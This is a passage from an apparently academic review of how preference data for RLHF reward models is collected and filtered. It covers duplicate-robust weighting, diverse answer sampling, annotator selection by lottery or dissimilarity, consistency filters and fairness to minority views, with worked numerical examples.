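where the last term, with a small constant $\lambda$, keeps the scores from growing without limit. The resulting scores rank answers by a weighted average win rate. If A, B and C each start with a third of the space, C and its exact copy end up with a sixth each. Together they count for as much as A does when B's average is calculated, so B's average returns to 0.575 and A regains its lead.

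The method provably limits how much adding a near-duplicate answer can change the scores. For any tolerance the developer sets, however small, there is a distance within which a new answer can be added near an existing one without changing any existing score by more than the tolerance. The scores of the two neighbouring answers also differ by no more than the tolerance. The proof assumes that each person values similar answers similarly, and that the data contain every pair of answers with its true win rate.

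Real data seldom meet the second condition, so Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on newly generated answers that each appeared in only one comparison. They had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They then trained neural networks on two datasets, one of which contained extra clones. Under standard reward learning, descriptions focusing on romance scored highest on average without the extra clones, but those focusing on art scored highest with them. Under the weighted method, the scores for all three topics barely changed.

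This shows that clones can change what a neural network learns, not just an idealised set of scores. The team built the clones into the data for a single question, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They point out that a model's ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide so sharply into topics.

The weights also have a drawback that the case study doesn't test: because they reward novelty, they can reward outliers. Suppose the 102 points on the line from the earlier example were answers instead of prompts, and the space of possible answers ran from 0 to 20. The outlier at 20 would be the nearest answer to everything above 15, so it would get a quarter of the total weight, while a typical answer in the crowd would get 0.5%. Every other answer's score would then depend heavily on how it compared with the outlier, even if the outlier were gibberish.

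Procaccia and colleagues interpret their loss as an estimate of what standard reward learning would find if people compared every possible answer in the space. That is a reasonable target only if the space contains answers worth comparing. As Halpern and colleagues note, developers using the method no longer have to detect duplicates, but they must choose an embedding, a distance measure and the limits of the space.

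### Options that never appear

No weighting method can recover a preference for an answer that nobody saw. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, annotators can say which is kindest or clearest, but their choices can't show whether they would have preferred a religious reply.

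To find out how common such gaps are, the team, most of whom worked at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The team had selected the other three by hand so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

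The main analysis used two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which place less importance on them. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions. A choice scored 0 if it reflected traditional or survival values, 0.5 if it was balanced and 1 if it reflected secular-rational or self-expression values. The team then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

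Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned to either side of the balanced answer. The people's scores spread widely around the middle in every country. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

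The 41% is the share of people who, on both dimensions, scored at least as high as the lowest model score on that dimension. The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. Americans chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random.

Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to leave these choices out of their main analysis. The default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. But without these choices, the data come only from occasions when people rejected the default. The remaining choices probably lean away from the default's values, which would make the models look less representative than they are. When the team included the default choices, people's scores moved towards self-expression,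 though many people in every country still fell on the survival side.

The exclusion also leaves little data about each person. About 14 of the 20 prompts a typical participant saw concerned these two dimensions. If an American chose the default for 61% of those, only five or six choices remain, or about three for each dimension. Someone with no leaning who picked randomly among the three other answers would get a score other than 0.5 about three quarters of the time. Some of the variation among people is therefore likely due to chance. A model's score averages over all the relevant prompts, so chance causes much less variation among models.

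### Asking for four different answers

In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt from each model and checked whether at least one expressed a given value. On average, only 15% of the sets of four included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably help.

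The problem is that the four answers are independent. If every prompt were alike, 15% coverage would mean each answer had a 4% chance of being traditional, since $1-0.96^4\approx0.15$. Reaching 60% coverage would take about 23 independent answers, far more than an annotator could be expected to read.

The team instead asked the model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%. The instruction named neither value, so the models could already write such answers but seldom did by default.

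To test whether this affects what a model can learn, the team used prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations about values and other topics. GPT-4o chose the answer in each set of four that best expressed a particular value, and the team trained Llama models on those choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the eight-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning and DPO, expressed the value better than the original model did.

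| Value | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Four diverse answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Asking one model for four different answers worked much better than collecting answers from 21 models. It helped even with values the models already favoured, because learning to prefer self-expression requires some answers that express it less. The paper reports gains for every method and value, but its figures contain an exception. When the team put examples in the prompt instead of training the eight-billion-parameter model, it scored 42.8% for survival values with diverse answers from one model and 49.4% with answers from 21 models.

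GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so the experiment is strong evidence about whether a model can learn a consistent preference from a set of answers, but it doesn't show whether people would be happier with the outcome. It also qualifies Oh and colleagues' case for random selection. A modern model's answers may vary enough in quality for a model to learn which ones are better, while hardly varying in the values they express.

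### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Each choice picks one answer out of four, so it can supply three comparisons. All four answers come from negatively correlated sampling, except in the first turn of a conversation, where one is the default. About 66% of the choices come from non-English conversations, and annotators explained their reasons for 44% of them.

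The dataset also contains useful repetition. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, whereas PRISM has one annotator per prompt. The typical annotator made 67 choices. One comparison per person cannot distinguish indifference from an even split between opposing camps, but Halpern and colleagues describe conditions under which two are enough.

The team's evidence that the method captures diverse values covers only the two dimensions they chose to measure. They call this result weaker than their finding that ordinary sampling misses those dimensions, and hope that later work with the dataset will test it. The annotators needed some English to follow the instructions, even when they judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese, and many had university degrees.

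Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) ran one such test in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They trained a reward model with a common part for everyone and a personal part for each annotator, using comparisons from 200 people in the English portion of the dataset, with a median of 225 per person. The common part correctly predicted 67% of new choices, three percentage points more than the reward model they started from. Adding the personal parts changed that accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For people outside the training data, learning a personal part from five comparisons made the predictions slightly worse.

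The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. In simulated data where people had opposing tastes, a person's own scores predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than someone else's did. The failure on real data could mean that annotators' choices depend more on the prompt than on stable personal values. The method may also have failed because it used fixed embeddings from a single reward model, which may not capture the differences that matter to people. Either way, offering more varied answers does not guarantee that a model will learn how individuals differ.

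*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found little sign that people who see a range of values simply choose the answer that agrees with them, a habit that would teach a model to flatter its users. Across 9,432 English comparisons from the dataset, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of cases and less agreeable in 15.7%.

### How a new option reorders the old ones

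Unlike removing copies, adding a different answer can also put B back ahead of A. Suppose a new answer, D, replaces the copy of C in the earlier example, and everyone likes D less than C. If 80% of people prefer A to D and 95% prefer B to D, A's average win rate is 0.667 and B's is 0.70.

The weighted method may not prevent this, because D is a new answer and deserves some weight of its own. A developer who asks for diverse answers also affects which answers the main ones are compared with. If the instruction regularly produces one extreme answer in each set, the reward model will favour whichever of the other answers beats it most often.

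Diverse answers still have an advantage, since a model cannot learn about values that are missing altogether. But a developer should check whether the ranking of the main answers changes when the unusual ones are left out. In the example, the direct comparison still favours A over B by 60% to 40%.

### When people accept several answers

In a comparison, annotators choose the better of two answers, but they may be content with both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Malaysia, where even the date of independence has two defensible answers. Malaya became independent in 1957, and the larger federation of Malaysia dates from 1963. An annotator who has to choose one date cannot record that the other is also acceptable.

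The team asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three people marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. For 44 (41%), no single answer had the most support, so any procedure that kept one winner would have had to break a tie.

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each judgement had been independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, an answer would have won a majority 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers, close to the 79% the team found. The same calculation predicts that 18% of prompts would have two or more answers acceptable to all three people, and the team found 21.5%. These totals show that participants were willing to accept most answers, but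 not that the answers appealed to different cultural viewpoints.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, although the paper gives only a few examples. In one, all three people accepted practical advice about a village proverb, and two also accepted an answer that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. Both answers are useful for different purposes. With 20 participants, the study can show that such cases exist but not how common they are in Malaysia or elsewhere.

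A reward model scores every answer and gives equally popular answers equal scores, so Chua and colleagues are not quite right that reward learning discards every acceptable answer except the winner. Most of the loss happens afterwards, during reinforcement learning. If everyone accepts both X and Y but 60% prefer X, their scores differ by only 0.41. With the same penalty of 0.1 as before, reinforcement learning still makes X about 58 times as likely as Y, so the model almost never gives Y. Users still get an answer they accept, but they see much less variety than they would have been happy with.

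The more serious case is when the winner is unacceptable to many people. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer X to Y, but 55 of those 60 would also accept Y, while the other 40 accept only Y. X wins 60 to 40, even though 95 people would accept Y and only 60 would accept X.

A third answer can reveal this. Let Z be a barely adequate answer, which people rank below anything they accept and above anything they don't. X beats Z 60% of the time and Y beats it 95% of the time. X's average win rate is then 0.60 and Y's is 0.675, so the reward model scores Y higher. Halpern and colleagues describe this tendency of the Borda count to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, which the rule's critics consider a bias towards blandness.

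Z changes the order of X and Y, just as D changed the order of A and B. The change looks like a fault in one case and an advantage in the other, but a developer can't tell which it is from comparisons alone, because they don't record which answers each person finds acceptable. Asking annotators whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which one they prefer, would supply that information even if the set had no answer like Z.

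## Annotators: choosing judges for difference or for proportion

The share of annotators who prefer an answer, or accept it, depends on who the annotators are. A developer can choose them for difference, so that their views vary as much as possible, or for proportion, so that they resemble some population. Suppose 90% of users prefer short answers, 10% prefer long ones, and the developer can hire ten people. A panel chosen for difference might have five of each. A proportional panel would have nine who prefer short answers and one who prefers long ones. If the panel were drawn at random, there would be about a 35% chance that nobody on it preferred long answers.

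The mixed panel reveals more about what the minority wants, because five people can describe it. But its votes would show a tie where users are split nine to one. The proportional panel gets the split right, but everything it reveals about the minority comes from one person, who may be unusual or careless.

### How the sample changes the winner

To study choices like this, researchers need to know who made each judgement. Few preference datasets record this, but PRISM, which supplied prompts for one of the experiments on diverse answers, does. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research. After each person filled in a survey about their background and values, the researchers asked them to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about their values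 and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

The team recruited samples for the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. But the dataset as a whole isn't representative of anywhere. Everyone in it speaks English, and the participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated.

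Kirk and colleagues used the two national samples to test how much the choice of judges matters. They drew a small group, found the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10, 20 or 50 people were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that served the population badly. Groups drawn only from men, only from white people or only from people aged 45 and over tended to pick models that suited people outside the group less well.

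In the US sample, 100 white people picked models that suited the whole population better than the models picked by 100 representative people, while non-white people picked models that suited it less well. This can happen when a majority and a minority have different favourites. Suppose three quarters of people rate model M four points above model N on average, and the other quarter rate it four points below. M then leads by two points overall. If the difference between one person's two ratings typically varies by about 30 points, a random panel of 100 picks M about 75% of the time, but a panel of 100 from the majority picks it about 91% of the time. The majority panel picks the population's favourite more reliably because it leaves out the group that tends to prefer N. A developer who measured only average satisfaction would conclude that leaving out the minority had improved the panel.

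No panel could have picked one model that satisfied most people. Even the model Americans chose most often was their favourite in only 45% of the opening turns where it appeared.

The rankings also changed with the participants' location. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Subject matter may explain some of this, since participants chose their own topics and at least one model did much better on controversial topics than on everyday ones. Chance also affected the rankings. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the order of the top ten models varied so much that their scores were nearly level.

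### Choosing the least similar annotator

In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested rules that choose annotators for difference. Their method uses active learning to pick the examples, then picks one person to label each. They compared four ways of picking that person.

The simplest rule is to pick an annotator at random. A second rule finds the rarest label in the data so far and picks the available person who has used it most. A third picks the person whose earlier examples were least like the new one. The last rule averages the embeddings of everything each person has labelled, together with the labels, and picks the person who is least similar on average to the others available.

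The most informative test used DICES, a set of 990 conversations with a chatbot. About 73 people judged whether each conversation was safe, unsafe or unclear. The model had to predict how the labels were spread, and the team measured its error by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real spread $P$ and the predicted spread $Q$,

$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=H\Big(\frac{P+Q}{2}\Big)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2},$$

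where $H$ is entropy. The divergence is 0 for a perfect prediction. The team also calculated it for each annotator separately, treating that person's own labels as the truth, and averaged the worst tenth. In this they followed the philosopher John Rawls's argument for judging a society by its worst-off members.

| How the annotator is chosen | Overall | Average annotator | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
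| At random | 0.100 | 0.186 | 0.453 |
| Most use of the rarest label | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.450 |
| Least familiar with similar examples | 0.103 | 0.186 | 0.447 |
| Least similar to the other annotators | 0.142 | 0.203 | 0.370 |
| No choice (all labels used) | 0.105 | 0.211 | 0.479 |

Picking the least similar annotator clearly improved the fit for the worst-served tenth but clearly worsened the overall fit. The other two rules barely differed from random choice.

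The trade-off follows from how the measure works. Suppose 90% of annotators call a conversation safe and 10% call it unsafe. A model that predicts exactly 90 to 10 has an overall divergence of 0. Measured against one person's label, using natural logarithms, its divergence is 0.04 for someone in the majority and 0.53 for a dissenter. If a selector over-represents dissenters until the model predicts 60 to 40, the dissenters' figure improves to 0.27, but the majority's worsens to 0.16 and the overall figure to 0.06. Only the 90-to-10 prediction matches the real spread, so lowering the dissenters' figure below 0.53 requires a less accurate prediction.

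A model can do better for dissenters on this measure by making less confident predictions, without predicting their labels more accurately. In the same example, a model that always predicted 50 to 50 would score 0.22 for the dissenters, better than either of the others. Something similar may have happened on DICES. The team also calculated F1, a score out of 100 for how well the model's top guess matches a person's labels. For the worst-served tenth, it was 16.7 with random annotators and 16.9 with the least similar ones. The model gave unpopular labels more probability, but its top guesses were hardly any better for the people who chose them.

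The collected labels follow the same pattern. Late in the process, choosing annotators at random had produced roughly the right amount of disagreement for 64% of conversations, compared with 17% for the least-similar rule, which usually produced too much. The least-similar rule had helped early on, when each conversation had only a few labels and most of them agreed. A developer with a small budget might therefore use it for the first few labels and then switch to random choice.

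Someone who clicks at random can also look unlike everyone else, so the rule may select careless annotators as well as dissenters. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that aiming for an even mix of labels can make a method too sensitive to noise and to very small minorities.

The trade-off almost disappeared on their two other datasets, which contain tweets labelled for moral content and social media comments rated for hatefulness. With examples chosen at random, the least-similar rule changed the figure for the worst-served tenth from 0.247 to 0.243 on the main tweet task and from 0.489 to 0.479 on the main comment task, and the overall fit barely changed. These datasets have only three or four labels per example, so the rule had few people to choose from. The experiments could only reuse existing labels, but a developer who hires new annotators could give the rule more people to choose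 from.

### A panel chosen by lottery

Citizens' assemblies usually aim for proportion. Their organisers use sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the panel resemble a population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition to PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* and called the method Democratic Preference Optimization.

They set quotas to match the adult population of the United States on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population, so a category covering half of all adults could have between 66 and 79 of the 145 seats. A larger panel was impossible because PRISM had too few people in some categories. The quotas apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel could have the right number of graduates and pensioners without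 including any retired graduates.

Many different panels can satisfy the quotas. The lottery assigns each panel a probability so that the smallest chance any person has of being selected is as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Two people with the same seven attributes have the same chance. People in scarce categories tend to have a higher chance, because more of the possible panels have to include them to meet the quotas.

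The team then trained models with DPO in two ways. Let $L_i$ be the average loss over all of person $i$'s comparisons, and let $\pi_i$ be that person's chance of selection. The hard scheme draws one panel $S$ and discards everyone else's data, while the soft scheme keeps everyone and weights them by their chance:

$$L_{\text{hard}}(S)=\frac{1}{145}\sum_{i\in S}L_i,\qquad L_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{145}\sum_{i}\pi_i L_i.$$

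Averaging within each person first keeps participants who made more comparisons from dominating. If one panel member made 80 comparisons and another made 20, each of the first member's comparisons counts a quarter as much as each of the second's. The soft weights multiply by the chance of selection because they simulate a selection that hasn't happened, whereas survey weights divide by it to correct for one that has.

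To test the results, Sana and colleagues used a list of 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle. Five versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model each answered all 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each question five times. An answer earned four points for first place and none for last.

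| Training data | People | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, with soft weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (original model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the unweighted model, the hard panel's model won 62% of the time and the softly weighted model won 52%. The order was the same with Llama models with one and three billion parameters, though the gaps were smaller.

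### Why one panel beat the weighted pool

The hard panel's lead over the soft weights is surprising because, for any given model, the soft loss is exactly the average of the hard loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. So both schemes represent the population equally well on average. Sana and colleagues suggest that the panel beat PRISM's own US sample because the lottery protects people in scarce categories and treats similar people alike. Those properties can't explain the panel's lead over the soft weights, which use the same lottery's probabilities.

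The panel should not be more precise than the soft scheme either. No chance of selection exceeds 1, so the soft scheme's Kish effective sample size is at least 145.

The panel may have been a lucky draw. The team drew only one for the test, and Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 PRISM participants disagree considerably about which models are best. The margins of error don't include this variation between panels, because they come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, not from drawing new panels.

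Repetition is at least as likely an explanation. Every model received 3,538 training updates, so those trained on less data saw each comparison more often. The trained models rank in the same order by number of passes, which the table gives as calculated from the published sizes, as they do by score, apart from the small difference between the two versions that used everyone. Because the models began without any training in following instructions, extra passes over a small set of conversations could have taught them to answer questions more competently, regardless of who the judges were.

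The team partly checked this by retraining the hard-panel model with 2,200 updates and the US-sample model with 2,100, which moved the parameters about as far as in the models trained on everyone. The models ranked in the same order, and the hard panel's score fell only slightly, to 2.44. But these two models had still made about twelve and seven passes over their data, respectively, compared with two for the others. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on 145 randomly chosen people with the same number of updates, which would show how much of the gain comes from the quotas.

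The panel's membership also counts against a simple explanation based on representation. Only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US study, and another 27 were in the UK study. This mostly non-American panel matched principles written by Americans better than PRISM's American sample did.

The fairest test compares the two versions that used everyone, since they trained on the same comparisons for the same number of updates. The weighted version beat the unweighted one 52% of the time, a small but measurable gain. The quotas may not explain all of that gain, because the weighted version, unlike the unweighted one, also gave each person's comparisons the same total weight before applying the quota weights.

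### Whether demographics stand in for opinions

Quotas can correct a pool's skew on a preference only to the extent that the preference varies with the attributes the quotas cover. Suppose graduates make up 80% of a pool but 40% of the population, and 60% of graduates and 40% of other people like detailed answers. Then 56% of the pool likes detailed answers, compared with an expected 48% of a panel with the right share of graduates.

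If the figures are 52% and 48% instead, the same quota moves the result by only 1.6 points. A panel of 145 is typically off by about four points by chance alone, so drawing a single panel would usually add more error than the quota removed. Weighting the whole pool would make the same correction with less noise, so the case for a quota-based panel depends on a strong link between demographics and opinion.

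In PRISM, people's demographics predict what they ask about, but only weakly. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised them. After they controlled for the type of conversation, 11% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel. But 84% of small clusters of nearly identical prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random groups would be. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

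Those results concern what people ask. The answers they prefer could follow demographics more closely than their questions do, or less closely. Van der Meer and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that demographics alone do not capture differences of opinion, which is why their rules use what people labelled and how they labelled it. As described earlier, combinations of attributes predict labels better than single attributes, but the lottery's quotas don't control combinations.

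Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas "imperfect proxies for values". Even a panel that exactly matches the country's mix of ages and religions may differ from the public in ways that no quota covers, such as how much its members enjoy trying new software. When Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023, 84% of participants had already used a language model, directly or inside another product.

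### Filters for agreement and for disagreement

A developer can choose judgements by comparing them with the predictions of an existing reward model, instead of choosing people by who they are. Some filters keep only the judgements the model fails to predict, to find what is distinctive about a group, while others keep only those it predicts correctly, to remove errors.

In the earlier example of 100 annotators, 70 preferred practical steps and 30 preferred mottoes. A general reward model would favour the steps. A disagreement filter would therefore keep only the 30 votes for mottoes, and an agreement filter would keep only the 70 for steps. Either way, the remaining votes would be unanimous, and a reward model trained on them would have no evidence of the original split.

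In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues tried a disagreement filter on PRISM data from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They wanted a reward model for each country, and reasoned that it would learn little from comparisons a general model already predicts. Their filter kept a comparison only if the general model gave the chosen answer less than a 50% chance of being preferred.

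The filter made predictions much worse when used alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on all of a country's comparisons predicted 62.1% of new choices correctly, averaged over the countries. Fine-tuning with the filter predicted 46.9% correctly, which is worse than chance, although the paper calls it "slightly worse". On the new choices that the general model got wrong, the filter raised accuracy from 27.4% to 63.0%. Together, these figures imply that it lowered accuracy from about 87% to about 35% on the choices the general model got right. The model trained with the filter had learned to contradict the general model, even though people in these countries agreed with the general model more often than not.

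The team's remedy was to give each comparison a weight that shrinks as the disagreement grows:

$$W=\min\big(e^{(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/\beta},\,1\big),$$

where $r$ is the general model's score, $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $\beta$ is a constant near 1. If the general model scored the rejected answer two points higher, the comparison counts about 14% as much as one on which they agree. The best version also loosened the filter, keeping comparisons to which the general model gave up to a 70% chance, so it no longer selected only disagreement.

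That version predicted 63.4% of all choices and 28.7% of those the general model got wrong. Both figures are only 1.3 points above ordinary fine-tuning, but it used little more than half of the data. It also did better than a random selection of the same size. The method therefore saves data, but it gives the least weight to the views furthest from the mainstream, on the theory that these are more likely to be errors or unwanted extremes. The paper states that the size of a disagreement isn't enough to tell whether it is an error, an unwanted extreme or a sincere cultural difference.

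In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used agreement filters to build some of the strongest open reward models of that year. They gathered 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million. At the largest scale, they kept a comparison automatically if their best reward model favoured the recorded choice, and sent most of the others to language models to decide. Another filter required the recorded choice to agree with a reward model trained only on human-checked data, and also with either the best reward model or the language model judges.

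They then reversed the labels on discarded comparisons and trained on those too. Their best model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. Most of the reversed labels had come from other models rather than from people. An earlier stage of the project included comparisons labelled by people, and new annotators and language models rechecked those labels.

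Annotators received written guidance for each comparison, drafted by a language model, and could use search engines and AI assistants, so their choices reflected much more than personal taste. In one test, human checking improved the reward model by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they had the guidance and tools. A developer would want this help for factual and programming questions, but on matters of taste the guidance may replace the judgement it was meant to support.

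Higher benchmark scores can't rule out harm to minorities. If 70 of 100 people prefer the practical steps, a reward model that favors the steps predicts 70% of the choices correctly, whether it gives the steps a 70% or a 99% chance of being preferred. Reversing the 30 dissenting votes in the training data would therefore not lower accuracy, but it would record 30 people as wanting the opposite of what they chose.

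### Dissent and carelessness

An agreement filter would do less harm if disagreement usually came from people who weren't paying attention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inattentive people by checking whether each person's ratings were consistent. One PRISM participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

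The team found 44 cases in which a person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, two ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these. In another 14, they judged that the person had made up a preference on the spot and could have gone either way, as with a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like misread tasks, and one looked like a sincere but unsettled view. These cases were selected because the ratings differed, so they don't show that most judgements in PRISM are empty.

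Some of the changes may also be more reasonable than they look. PRISM participants rated several answers side by side, and the same greeting might deserve a low score next to a friendlier one and a high score next to an error message. For this reason, Sana and colleagues compared scores only within a single turn. A person's scores can drift by 50 points without changing which answers they choose.

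The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings by 100 people of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the less consistent annotators to reduce noise would therefore have made the data stricter. The paper reports that doing so reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

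Age, ethnicity, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators. A developer could remove the inconsistent half, check that every demographic group still had its proper share, and not notice that it had also removed the lenient people.

However, the measure of inconsistency used for these results compares the spread of a person's ratings on one theme, such as cruelty to animals, with the spread of randomly chosen ratings by the same person. It does not compare repeated judgements. Someone who rates every prompt about animals at 90 therefore looks more consistent than someone who gives teasing a cat 20 and torturing one 95, though the second person may have read the prompts more carefully. Chance may also explain part of the effect on verdicts. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half reversed 17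 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half reversed 11.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a test that needs no repeated questions. Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. If one always comes from a much stronger model, attentive users should usually choose it, and users who click at random should choose it half the time. With $\mu$ for the share of choices the stronger model would win among attentive people, and $\eta$ for a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1,

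$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model})=\tfrac12+\eta\,\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big).$$

If $\mu$ is 0.98 and a user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, the estimate of $\eta$ is 0.5, so the method would treat this user as attentive only half the time. But a fully attentive user who prefers the weaker model's short, plain answers in about a quarter of cases would also pick the stronger model 74% of the time.

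A more determined dissenter might pick the stronger model in only 15 of 50 comparisons. Random guessing would produce a count that low about once in 300 tries, so this person is almost certainly not guessing. But because $\eta$ can't be negative, the formula can at best set their attentiveness to zero. A filter based on it would discard a user whose choices are among the least random in the data.

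In Cai and Li's experiments, removing the 20% of users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate by one to six percentage points. But all 400 users were simulated, and every attentive one followed the same reward model, so the filter could not have removed anyone who sincerely disagreed. Cai and Li acknowledge that if $\mu$ can vary freely from user to user, taste and attention are "generally unidentifiable". They suggest grouping users who are likely to share preferences, which requires the developer to know in advance who agrees with whom.

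Showing people the same pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, gives better evidence. Someone who clicks at random repeats their choice half the time. A dissenter who prefers the unpopular answer with probability 0.9 repeats it $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the time, and ten or twenty such pairs are usually enough to tell the two apart. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including a small set of repeated items for this purpose. Repeats won't catch someone who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time, because their choices will look consistent.

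Another approach is to compare dissenters with one another. Two people who click at random agree half the time, while two who share a firm minority view agree 82% of the time. The comparison requires several people's judgements of the same pair of responses, which Community Alignment has for some of its prompts.

Neither check can separate carelessness from a weak preference. Someone who picks one answer with probability 0.6 repeats their choice 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone guessing, and it would take about 2,500 repeated pairs to tell the two apart reliably. Removing everyone whose choices look random can therefore also remove people who had no strong preference. Suppose half of a group prefers X with probability 0.9 and the other half picks either answer equally often. X wins 70% of the comparisons, a score gap of 0.85. Without the second half, X wins 90% and the gap is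 2.20. The larger gap is right if those people were careless, but if they read both answers and liked them equally, removing them overstates how much the group agrees.

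## Representation: how much weight a rare view should get

Choosing annotators, prompts or answers changes how much each person's view counts in training. Whether a change is unfair depends on how much the view ought to count, which no measurement of the data can settle. The ethical complaint against novelty-seeking selection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training data partly decides how a shared system treats people.
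2. People with equal stakes in the system should have an equal say in it.
3. Novelty filters give people an unequal say.
4. Novelty filters therefore need a justification, and efficiency alone does not supply one.

The first premise is true, but its importance varies. In the earlier example of two groups who disagreed about length, a small change in the mixture made no visible difference, but a large one reversed the answer everyone got. The premise matters most when a single answer has to serve people who disagree, as in that example.

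The second premise conflates equal consideration with equal say. A hospital should give equal consideration to every patient's pain, but it doesn't let patients vote on one another's treatment. Coyne (2026) adds in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) that companies have something like a property right over how their products talk, so nobody else needs a vote on whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. That argument is good for tone but much weaker for a system that helps decide who gets a job interview.

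Novelty filters give people an unequal say, as the third premise holds, but so does random selection from most pools, because people who write more prompts have more influence. Anyone who objects to novelty filters for this reason should also object to random selection, and ask for a limit on the number of prompts per person or a weight for each person.

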